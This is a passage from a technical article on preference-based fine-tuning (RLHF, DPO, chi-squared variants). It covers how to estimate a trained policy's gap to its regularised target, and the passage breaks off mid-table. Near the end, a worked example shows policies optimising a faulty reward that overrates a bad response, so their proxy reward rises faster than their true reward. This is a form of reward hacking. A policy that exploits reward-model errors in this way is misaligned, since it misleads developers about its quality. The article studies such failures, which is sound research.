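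With exact rewards and unlimited data, both methods reach the same target, so the penalty lowers their expected reward by the same amount. Comparing the rows term by term would wrongly favour DPO, because the e^(−c/β) in its first term vanishes much faster than the β in the other. In the example, the target's expected reward is below the greedy policy's by 0.650 at β = 1, 0.236 at β = 0.5 and 0.00007 at β = 0.1. This gap shrinks exponentially because A leads the next-best response by a whole point. A linear term is a cautious bound that also holds when the best responses are nearly tied.

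The sampling terms seem to favour PPO, because only DPO's has the factor 1/β. However, Xu and colleagues treat the reward model as trained on separate data, so the reward error term includes the error from fitting it. If that model was trained on a similar number of comparisons, this term could easily be the largest in the row.

DPO's bound requires a compromise over β, since lowering it shrinks the first term and inflates the second. Setting 1/β proportional to log n makes the first term negligible and leaves a sampling term of order log n/√n. (The published text gives this as the choice of β itself, but the stated rate follows only if it is the choice of 1/β.)

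These results give only a weak upper bound on S. The greedy policy beats any opponent at least as often as the target does, and a reward lead of x raises a win probability above one half by at most x/4. S is therefore at most a quarter of the reward shortfall, or 0.225 for the learned policy. For a policy that matches the target exactly, the bound is still 0.163, however many comparisons the developer collects. The reference error also overstates the problem as measured by S. Under the conditions in which DPO finds its minimiser, it reaches the target defined by the reference in its loss, even if another model wrote the training responses.

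### When a model class is too small

The rates above assume that the true reward or the target is among the candidates. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and compare two-step RLHF with DPO. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by the regularised objective.

| Trainable rewards include the true one | Trainable policies include the target | Outcome |
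|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the target |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best trainable policy; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the target; RLHF may fall short |
| No | No | Either may do better |

The small example from Gopalan and colleagues belongs in the second row. DPO moved the example's single parameter in the wrong direction, whereas RLHF with the true reward would have chosen the best value. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can still fail in such cases when given fresh comparisons, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the regularised objective.

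For the third row, suppose the reward model in the three-response example must give A and B the same reward. When fitted to unlimited comparisons of reference responses, it scores both 1.33 points above C. The optimum for that reward is (0.316, 0.475, 0.209), which has a regularised gap of 0.100 and an S of 0.052. DPO with an unrestricted policy would reach the target. The reward model's limitation matters in practice because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

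RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the reward and policy classes are both too small but correspond exactly, so that each trainable reward is the implied reward of some trainable policy. In this case, online DPO, which collects new comparisons as it trains, can outperform both.

With finite data, Shi and colleagues construct a task that favours RLHF even though both classes are large enough. The reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features achieves about k log d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the second is 29 times smaller, leaving constants aside. But fitting that reward model means searching over all sets of k features, which is usually impractical. A more practical estimator, which penalises the summed size of the weights, has an error bound of order √(k log d/n). This is smaller than DPO's lower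 bound only while n is below about 29,000, so the theory does not show that RLHF with this estimator is better on larger datasets. The result also depends on the reward being sparse and on the developer using that sparsity.

### Chi-squared regularisation and its successors

One response to poor coverage is to change the penalty. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1,

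averages the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence averages only its logarithm. The policy that gives D 52% of the time has a KL divergence of 3.0 from the reference and a chi-squared divergence of 266. D's inflated reward of 8 is enough to pay for the first but not the second. If we maximise the same faulty reward minus a chi-squared penalty of weight 1, D's share is only 0.5%.

Barla and colleagues describe χ²PO, a 2024 version of DPO that uses this penalty. Its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and holds for general policy classes. But the penalty also moves the optimum, so models trained with it need their own benchmark. With the true rewards, the chi-squared optimum at weight 1 is (0.33, 0.345, 0.325), and the KL-regularised target beats it often enough to give S = 0.071.

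The guarantee for χ²PO also assumes that the reference policy generated the training responses, which is often untrue. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which drops this assumption and keeps the KL objective. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a cautious version of DPO on each. It then adjusts the resulting policies' probabilities to a common scale and scores each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it. A lucky win for D would fall in only one subset, so its score would stay low because of the other policies. Their proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, where each entry has its own parameter. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on ordinary DPO.

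Wu and colleagues' proof that a method can do without pessimism is compatible with the use of pessimism in χ²PO and PEPO. Bounded rewards and a KL penalty already ensure all-policy coverage, but with a constant that is exponential in 1/β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor e^(2/β) in Wu and colleagues' sample size is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1, so pessimism is most valuable when the penalty is weak.

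## Estimating the gap for a trained model

The bounds depend on quantities that a developer rarely knows, such as the largest reward error or the coverage factor. A developer can instead estimate S directly by sampling. The learned policy is easy to sample, but the target policy is defined only by a formula, with no network to generate its responses. Generating from it one token at a time would require the average of e^(r/β) over all possible completions of each partial response. The usual solution is to draw responses from the reference policy and reweight them.

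### Reweighting reference responses

Suppose the developer has a reward model r and, for now, trusts it. For each prompt:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and several from the learned policy, and score them all with r.
2. Give each reference response the weight exp(r/β), then divide by the sum of the weights for that prompt.
3. For each reference response, average σ(r − r′) over the rewards r′ of the learned policy's responses.
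4. Add up these averages using the weights, and subtract 1/2.

The mean over prompts estimates S. In the example, reweighting the reference's probabilities by 7.39, 2.72 and 1 gives the target's probabilities, and the weighted sum is 0.551.

The weights must sum to one within each prompt, because Z differs between prompts and the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each one. Normalising them across all prompts together would let a few prompts with high rewards dominate the estimate.

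Unequal weights reduce the effective number of samples. A standard measure of this loss is the *effective sample fraction*, (Σw)² / (n Σw²), which is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/n when one response has all the weight. In the example it is 0.57 at β = 1, so 1,000 reference responses give roughly the same precision as 570 drawn from the target. The table shows how the fraction falls as β decreases, both in the example and for a reference policy whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, where the fraction is exp(−1/β²).

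| β | Example | Normal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

In the example, the fraction can't fall below 0.2 because the reference already gives the best response a fifth of the time. A language model's best responses are usually far rarer, so the fraction can be much smaller. In general, it is at most exp(−KL(π*_β || π_ref)). If this KL divergence is 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), the fraction is at most 1/22,000.

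Too few draws per prompt also bias the estimate towards the reference. With a single draw, the normalised weight is always 1, so the procedure measures how often the reference beats the learned policy. In the example, this gives −0.081 on average, and two draws give −0.031. The bias then shrinks roughly as 0.15/n, where n is the number of draws per prompt, so reducing it to 0.0015 takes about a hundred draws. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias, because it is similar for every prompt.

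### The KL divergence and log Z

The regularised reward gap needs KL(π || π*_β). Taking logarithms in the formula for the target and averaging over the learned policy's responses gives

KL(π || π*_β) = KL(π || π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z.

In the example this is 0.124 − 1.1 + 1.027 = 0.051. The developer can estimate the first two terms by sampling responses and averaging, using the reward and both models' log-probabilities. Even the estimate of the first term, a KL divergence, can be noisy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, call estimating it a very high-dimensional problem, and they found large differences in response length that their estimated KL divergences did not reflect.

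The last term depends only on the reference, the reward and β, and it sets the best attainable score, β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives this. Two checkpoints of the same run therefore share log Z, and a developer can tell which is closer to the target without knowing its value. But without log Z, the developer can't tell whether the remaining gap is 0.051 or 5.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) writes Z as the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. This average is hard to estimate because rare responses with high rewards make up most of it. If β = 0.1 and rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the responses that contribute most lie about ten standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million draws usually lies below five. Even in the example, ten draws from the reference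 policy miss A 11% of the time. When they do, the estimate of log Z at β = 0.1 is at most 10, while the true value is 18.4.

These errors mostly make the model look closer to its target than it is. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, which makes the estimated KL divergence too low as well.

Samples from the learned policy can help, because training should have moved it towards the responses that matter. Let

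u(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y).

Averaged over the learned policy's responses, u equals Z and log u equals J_β(π)/β. Hence

KL(π || π*_β) = log E[u] − E[log u].

An estimate from this formula cannot be negative, and it is zero when u is constant, as it is at the target. In the example, u is 3.69 for A, 2.72 for B and 1.67 for C. These weights are much more even than the previous ones, and the effective sample fraction rises from 0.57 to 0.92.

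The formula, however, requires that the policy sometimes give every response that the target gives. A policy that always answers A has the same u for every response it gives, so the estimated divergence is zero, although the true value is 0.637. Even when the policy meets the requirement, a finite sample may leave out some of those responses. Estimating log Z from samples of both the learned policy and the reference policy can help detect the problem. Both estimates tend to be too low, so the larger is usually the better one. A much larger estimate from the reference samples suggests that the learned policy has dropped good responses.

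### Best-of-n as a stand-in

People can't judge a weighted average, so they need actual responses from the target to compare. *Rejection sampling* produces exact samples from the target. It draws a response from the reference, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. In the example, this keeps 38% of draws. For a language model, r_max is usually unknown, and with a weak penalty almost every draw is rejected.

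*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that takes less compute. It draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). With λ = β, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the target as n grows. For small n, it falls short of the target by exactly the bias of the reweighted estimate. In the example, soft best-of-2 beats the learned policy 46.9% of the time, while the target beats it 55.1% of the time.

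Ordinary best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring response, is more common. Many papers treat the upper bound on its KL divergence from the reference, log n − (n − 1)/n, as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that this can greatly overstate the divergence. If the reference chooses between two responses with equal probability and one is better, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. When responses can tie, n/(n + 1) is also only an upper bound on the noiseless win rate against the reference.

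Both formulas are accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat. If the reference assigns no response a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. Repeats are likely when a prompt has one obvious answer. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the KL formula loose even at n of about 20 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the selected response and follows the true divergence closely in their tests. It helps less in the three-response example, where its average for best-of-3 is 0.417, compared with 0.432 from the formula and a true value of 0.361.

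| Policy | A, B, C | KL from reference | KL formula | Beats the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.360, 0.390, 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 50.2% |
| Best-of-3 | 0.488, 0.387, 0.125 | 0.361 | 0.432 | 55.3% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.590, 0.347, 0.063 | 0.560 | 0.636 | 58.6% |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 | 0.323 | – | 55.1% |

Best-of-3 gives an S of 0.053, close to the correct 0.051, but best-of-2 would make training look nearly finished, and best-of-4 would give a gap of 0.086. The natural rule is to choose n so that best-of-n is as far from the reference as the target is. However, calculating the target's distance again requires log Z, because the distance is E[r]/β − log Z, with the expectation under the target.

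The case for best-of-n rests mainly on a 2024 result by Gui and colleagues. They found that, at each KL divergence, its win rate against the reference is within one percentage point of the highest possible, with the largest difference at n = 2. Their proof assumes that the response with the higher reward always wins and that rewards are continuous, so that no two responses tie. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy weights each response by e^(cQ), where Q is the percentile of its reward among the reference's responses and c sets the KL divergence. The KL-regularised target uses the reward itself instead of the percentile. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n's win rate against the reference can therefore be at most one point below the target's, and may well be higher, so a developer who uses best-of-n as a stand-in for the target is more likely to overstate the shortfall than to understate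 it.

Similar win rates do not imply similar policies. Beirami and colleagues plot both families for a three-response model and find that the policies can differ widely even when their curves of win rate against KL divergence almost coincide. In the table, best-of-3 has a KL divergence of 0.025 from the target, about half the learned policy's 0.051, so it is a poor substitute for the target when measuring KL(π || π*_β).

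*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that, for a fixed n, best-of-n is not guaranteed in general to approximate the target, and in its illustration the two distributions are not close until n is about 50. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares their densities for continuous rewards. Best-of-n multiplies the reference density by nF(r)^(n−1), where F(r) is the share of reference responses with reward at most r, and the target multiplies it by e^(r/β)/Z. These factors agree only if F(r) is proportional to e^(r/(β(n−1))), meaning that rewards fall short of the maximum by an exponentially distributed amount with mean β(n − 1). Nothing ensures that a real reward model produces that distribution on every prompt. Best-of-n also moves about equally far from the reference on every prompt where repeated responses are unlikely, whereas the target stays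 close to the reference when all responses have similar rewards.

### How many comparisons

If responses from the target or a stand-in are available, judges can compare them with the learned policy's. After n independent comparisons, the target's measured win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Separating a win rate from 0.5 by two standard errors therefore takes about 1/S² comparisons, where S is the gap between the win rate and 0.5. A win rate of 0.551 takes about 390 comparisons, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

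With 390 comparisons, the observed share passes the two-standard-error threshold only half of the time. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about 785. The comparisons should also use different prompts where possible, because a hundred judgements on one prompt reveal little about other prompts.

Averaging the predicted probabilities σ(r − r′) removes the randomness of individual labels. In the example, about 50 reference draws would be enough to distinguish the gap from zero, given plenty of draws from the learned policy. But the estimate can only be as good as the reward model, whereas collecting fresh human labels also tests the reward model.

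Judges make mistakes beyond the noise that the Bradley-Terry model already includes. Suppose a judge reverses each label at random with probability ε. The target's observed win probability becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2),

so the measured gap is (1 − 2ε)S. The required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². With ε = 0.1, the gap in the example appears as 0.041 and takes about 610 comparisons to detect. With ε = 0.2, it appears as 0.030 and takes about 1,080.

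Dividing by 1 − 2ε corrects the estimate if ε is known, but ε can't be determined from a judge's accuracy on human labels. Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model that matched 68.8% of the labels in its evaluation data. Some of the mismatches may come from disagreement between people, so ε could be well below 0.312. For example, if two people agree on 73% of pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did, a judge that copied one person's labels but reversed 9% of them would match the other person's 68.8% of the time.

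Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they can move the estimate in either direction. Randomising the order of the two responses turns one systematic error, a bias towards the response in a particular position, into a random error. A judge that picks the first response regardless of quality in 20% of cases then behaves like one with ε = 0.1. Xu and colleagues shuffle the order for their language-model judge, and Zhang and Ranganath average the judge's probabilities over both orders. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for long answers, so for summaries Xu and colleagues also tell the judge to prefer the shorter summary if it is still clear.

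### Reusing old comparisons

Developers often already have comparisons between responses from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues compare three ways to use these comparisons to estimate how often the learned policy would beat the reference. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two responses in a comparison, let L be 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, and let g(y, y′) be a fitted model of the probability that y beats y′.

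**The direct estimator** samples new responses from the learned policy and averages g over pairs of new and old responses. Errors in g therefore carry over into the estimate.

**The importance-sampling estimator** uses the recorded labels to find the winning response in each comparison, averages the ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) over those winners, and halves the result. In the example, the ratios are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C. When both responses come from the reference policy, A wins 30.4% of comparisons, B 34.2% and C 35.5%, so the estimate is ½(2 × 0.304 + 1 × 0.342 + 0.6 × 0.355) = 0.581, the correct value. This method needs no preference model, but it needs the right reference probabilities, and a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the estimate.

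**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the direct estimate and adds the average of

½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [L − g(y₁, y₂)].

If g is right, the second bracket averages zero on every pair, so errors in the ratios don't bias the estimate. If g is wrong but the ratios are right, the added term removes the error on average. For example, if g is 0.5 for every pair in the example, the direct estimate is 0.5, the added term averages 0.081, and the total is again 0.581. When both g and the ratios are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of their errors, so it can be much smaller than either.

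Xu and colleagues tested this on the openings of IMDb film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and Bradley-Terry labels. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on reviews to serve as the reference, then trained it further with DPO. In direct simulation, the trained policy beat the reference with probability 0.681. They then ran the estimator 500 times for each combination of right and wrong preference model and reference. The wrong preference model returned random numbers, and the wrong reference was the model before any fine-tuning. With both inputs wrong, the error was large and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. It was substantially smaller with one input correct, and close to zero by 1,500 comparisons with both correct.

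Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model are less reassuring. The table converts the reported mean squared errors into typical errors in win probability.

| Comparisons | Both right | Wrong preference model | Wrong reference | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.515 |
| 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.214 |

In theory, the error shrinks to zero as data accumulate if either input is correct. But with the wrong preference model, the error barely changed between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, probably because Xu and colleagues capped the ratios at 100, which limits the noise but stops the correction from working fully. An error of 0.129 would be too large to detect a gap like the example's 0.051. With both inputs correct, 3,000 old comparisons give an error of 0.020, while 3,000 new ones between the two policies would give at most 0.009. Reusing labels saves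 money, but in this test it takes roughly five old labels to match the precision of one new one.

The estimator also works for the target, whose ratio is w(y) = e^(r(y)/β)/Z, so the difference between the two estimates gives the anchored gap. But using that ratio reintroduces all the difficulties with log Z and uneven weights.

### Expected and observed win rates

Zhang and Ranganath measured something very close to the anchored gap in trained language models. They made their starting models by fine-tuning the open model Pythia-2.8b on the responses in two conversation datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used a judge model trained on each dataset to relabel all the preferences and later to measure win rates, so they knew the true preferences exactly. They also sharpened the judge's probabilities, turning a 60% preference into 88%, which makes win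 rates look more extreme than human labels would.

Reweighting the starting model's responses as above gives the win rate expected of each method's optimal policy against the starting model. After training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses matched its expected rate, as did DPO at larger β. RLHF and DPO at smaller β fell well short.

SFT succeeds partly because its target is low. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win probability of its optimum is only 1/2 plus twice the variance of P(y ≻ π_ref) over the reference's responses, which is 55% in the example, compared with 63% for the KL-regularised target. The estimated shortfalls at small β may be too small. At β = 0.001, nearly all the weight falls on the best response in the sample, so a finite sample will usually underestimate the target's expected win rate.

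To test whether a poor reward model explained RLHF's shortfall, Zhang and Ranganath replaced the reward model with the true preference probabilities, but the results got worse. They also tried a version of RLHF that subtracts the reward of a response sampled from the starting model. The subtracted reward doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so it leaves the optimum unchanged and only makes the gradients noisier. The table gives the observed win rates over the starting model, in per cent.

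| Data and method | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RLHF | 70 | 64 | 69 | 55 |
| Anthropic, RLHF with subtracted term | 52 | 55 | 69 | 57 |
| Anthropic, true preferences | 42 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| OpenAssistant, RLHF | 62 | 64 | 67 | 58 |
| OpenAssistant, RLHF with subtracted term | 61 | 62 | 73 | 60 |
| OpenAssistant, true preferences | 50 | 44 | 54 | 46 |

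If training reached the optimum, the win rate would fall from left to right in every row, because a stronger penalty allows less improvement. No row falls consistently, and some runs finished below 50%, which is worse than where they started. The subtracted term lowered the win rate by 19 percentage points in one setting and raised it by 6 in another, even though it cannot affect the optimum.

Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective, β and preference model, the final training loss correlated with the win rate (p = 0.00008). Neither the preference model (p = 0.97) nor β (p = 0.13) correlated reliably with it, and the three ways of transforming the win probability in the objective gave statistically indistinguishable results. These p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effects, and the losses are not strictly comparable because different objectives have different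 scales. All the runs used one small model, one implementation of PPO and 100 test prompts, so better-tuned training might close much of the gap. Even so, the results show that one can't infer a model's win rate from the optimum of its objective.

### DPO's loss is not a measurement

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons not to use the DPO loss in place of a measured gap, even though training already computes it. First, the loss on a fixed dataset depends only on the responses in that dataset, so it can improve while the policy shifts probability to bad responses outside it. Second, even with fresh responses from the current policy, the loss measures how well the policy's implied margins predict the labels, not how often its responses win.

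Their second point holds in a case with three responses, β = 1 and Bradley-Terry preferences. The first response beats the second 90% of the time, the second beats the third 60% of the time, and the starting policy is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). They compare two trained policies:

| Policy | DPO loss | Win rate over the start | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
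| (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, but it wins slightly less often and has moved slightly further from the starting policy, so it is worse on both terms of the regularised objective. The second policy has the higher loss mainly because it has made the third response very rare. Under DPO, this implies that the second response beats the third 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Overstating that preference raises the loss but does not lower the win rate, which depends only on how often the policy gives each response.

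With good coverage, a loss very close to its minimum guarantees a small gap, but that minimum is unknown. Further from the minimum, the checkpoint with the lower loss can have the larger gap. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by measured win rate and, for RLHF, training with several random seeds.

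## What a small gap does not show

Two policies that win about equally often against each other may still behave very differently, and the KL-regularised optimum may not have been worth reaching. All the calculations below assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so none of these problems comes from a failure of that model.

### Different policies with a gap of zero

Suppose every answer from the target has reward 0, while the learned policy gives an answer with reward +c half of the time and one with reward −c otherwise. The target wins with probability

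½σ(−c) + ½σ(c) = 1/2,

because σ(−c) and σ(c) add up to one. S is therefore zero for every c. With c = 5, half of the learned policy's answers would lose to the target's more than 99% of the time. The excellent answers in the other half cancel them in the average, but they don't help the users who received the bad ones.

The difference appears when the opponent changes. With c = 2, against an opponent whose answers all have reward 1, the target wins 26.9% of comparisons and the learned policy wins 38.9%. Against an opponent whose answers all have reward −1, the target wins 73.1% and the learned policy 61.1%. The anchored gap is −0.12 against the strong opponent and +0.12 against the weak one. A developer who sees S near zero can run both comparisons to check whether the learned policy's rewards vary more than the target's.

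If two policies have the same win probability against opponents at every reward level, their rewards must have the same distribution. A response with reward r beats an opponent with reward z exactly when r plus noise from the logistic distribution exceeds z. The win probabilities therefore give the full distribution of reward plus noise. The noise's characteristic function is known and never zero, so dividing it out recovers the distribution of the reward.

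### Gains on some prompts, losses on others

S also averages over prompts, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. Suppose the example's rewards apply to every prompt, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged on half of the prompts but overshoots to the greedy policy on the rest. The gap is 0.132 on the first half and −0.136 on the second, so S is −0.002. However, the average regularised reward gap is 0.482, larger than the reference policy's 0.327.

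Averaging the absolute gap per prompt gives 0.134 and removes this cancellation, but label noise inflates the average. With ten labels per prompt, even a policy identical to the target would show an average absolute gap of 0.123. Splitting each prompt's labels into two halves, computing the signed gap in each, and multiplying the results avoids this problem. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average the product equals the squared gap. The square root of its mean over prompts is 0.134 here. A simpler check is to report the signed gap separately for each kind of prompt, such as coding or medical questions, though gains and losses can still cancel within a group.

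None of these checks detects cancellation within a single prompt. The even mix of +c and −c would pass them all.

### Policies that beat one another in a cycle

Single responses to one prompt can't beat one another in a cycle under the Bradley-Terry model, because the response with the higher reward is always the favourite. Policies can. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt a classic puzzle about dice. Each of three policies chooses evenly among three scores, and the higher score always wins:

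- π₁: 2, 4, 9
- π₂: 1, 6, 8
- π₃: 3, 5, 7

In five of the nine possible pairings π₁ beats π₂. By the same count π₂ beats π₃, and π₃ beats π₁.

The cycle remains when labels are noisy. If the Bradley-Terry rewards are ten times these scores, the better response wins any pairing more than 99.99% of the time, and each policy still beats the next in about 55.6% of comparisons. If the rewards are the scores themselves, the policies' win probabilities fall to 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%, all still above 50%.

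Let π₁ be the target, with the larger rewards. People who compared π₂ with π₃ directly would prefer π₂ 55.6% of the time, but π₃ looks clearly better when judged by S, which is 0.056 for π₂ and −0.056 for π₃.

The cycle can be stronger with several prompts, even if each policy always gives the same response to the same prompt. Suppose the rewards on three equally common prompts are (20, 40, 90) for the first policy, (10, 60, 80) for the second and (30, 50, 70) for the third. The first policy beats the second on two of the three prompts, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Munos and colleagues arrange the scores in the same way for a different purpose.

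All three policies have the same average reward, and cycles probably matter mainly when this is so. According to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018), when dice have many faces drawn independently and uniformly from an interval, the die with the larger sum very likely wins more often. We should therefore expect few cycles among policies whose average rewards clearly differ, although the result does not cover policies with a few extreme rewards.

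A developer choosing between two policies should compare them directly rather than rely on their gaps to a common target. Ranking by expected reward also rules out cycles, but it can disagree with the direct comparison. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, log 2 and log 9. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one otherwise has an expected reward of 0.732. A policy that always gives the middle response has a lower expected reward, 0.693, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first policy.

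### Why very bad answers count like bad ones

The logistic function is almost flat for large differences in reward. Suppose a target policy's answers all have the same reward, and a learned policy matches the target except that 1% of the learned policy's answers are 5 points worse. The preference gap S is then 0.00493. If those answers are 50 points worse instead, the loss in expected reward grows from 0.05 to 0.5, but S rises only to 0.00500.

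*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

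One difficulty is statistical. A response that is 50 points worse would win about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so no dataset can distinguish that difference from one of 20 points. Comparing intermediate responses solves this. If 25 steps of 2 points connect the two responses, the better one wins 88% of the time at each step, and 1,000 comparisons per step are enough to estimate the whole difference with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

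The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward difference measures how reliably people agree on the winner, and they can agree perfectly even when the difference between the responses is trivial. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* recommends solving this with *cardinal* feedback, which means asking people how much better one response is as well as which one they prefer. A developer who mainly fears serious mistakes might need only a separate severity grade for each losing answer.

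### Rare harmful outputs

Suppose training moves 0.1% of the learned policy's probability to a disastrous response. This changes S by at most 0.001, by the total variation bound, and detecting a gap that small takes about a million judged comparisons. If the policy matched the target beforehand, S typically rises by only about 0.0005, which takes about four million comparisons to detect.

A reader who can recognise the disastrous response can search for it directly, which takes thousands of responses instead of millions of comparisons. Among 3,000 responses from the learned policy, it will appear at least once with probability 95%.

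A bound on total variation limits how much more probable a rare event can become, but only in absolute terms. If TV(π*_β, π) is at most 0.01, the probability of any event under the learned policy can exceed its probability under the target by at most one percentage point. An event that happens once in a million responses under the target could therefore happen about once in a hundred under the learned policy.

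KL(π || π*_β) gives a tighter limit, because it grows with the ratio of the probabilities. At a divergence of 0.05, close to the example's, Pinsker's inequality would allow the one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 0.158. Merging all responses into "event" and "no event" and solving for the largest allowed probability gives 0.0064, which is still 6,400 times the target's rate. Limiting this multiple directly requires a bound on π(y)/π*_β(y) for every response, which no finite sample can verify. Even a policy that matches the target exactly will produce harmful answers as often as the target does.

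Safety-trained models do produce such rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. They first used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 responses to each request. The table shows, for three of the models, how many requests received at least one harmful answer.

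| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |

A language model classified which answers were harmful, so the right-hand column depends heavily on its accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

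Plain sampling needs many more samples for rarer events. If a harmful answer has probability 10⁻⁴, 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model, adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from about 500 samples. The same kind of reweighting estimates the target's win rate from reference responses.

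Some prompts are also much riskier than others, and a small test set may miss the worst of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p, the probability of a harmful output, for each test prompt and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time, so a developer would still want a safety margin. S cannot provide such a forecast at any realistic sample size.

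### When the target itself is poor

S measures the distance to a target defined by a reward and β, so a small S does not show that the reward or β was well chosen. Suppose a developer reverses the rewards in the example by mistake, scoring A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2. The optimum for these rewards at β = 1 is (0.042, 0.173, 0.784). A policy that reaches it has S = 0 against the developer's target, but it loses to the true target 72% of the time and to the untrained reference 59% of the time.

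If the trained policy matches the optimum for a wrong reward, human comparisons between the two will not reveal the error. The policies are identical, so each wins half of the comparisons whoever judges them. To detect the error, the developer needs to compare the trained policy with one that does not depend on the reward, such as the reference policy, and to use judges other than the reward model.

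A large β can also make the gap small, even when the rewards are correct, because it keeps the target close to the reference. At β = 10, the target is (0.227, 0.308, 0.465), and the untrained reference has a gap of only 0.013. Reporting the target's win rate against the reference prevents readers from mistaking a small gap for evidence of better answers. That win rate is 51.3% at β = 10, compared with 63.2% at β = 1, so reaching the β = 10 target exactly would hardly improve the answers.

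Real reward errors are subtler than a reversal. The reference gives response D in place of C once in a thousand responses. D is as bad as C, but after a lucky win the reward model scores it at 8. Each trained policy in the table is the exact optimum for this faulty reward at its β, so S measured against that optimum is zero for all of them. The *proxy reward* is the average score from the reward model.

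| β | KL from the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
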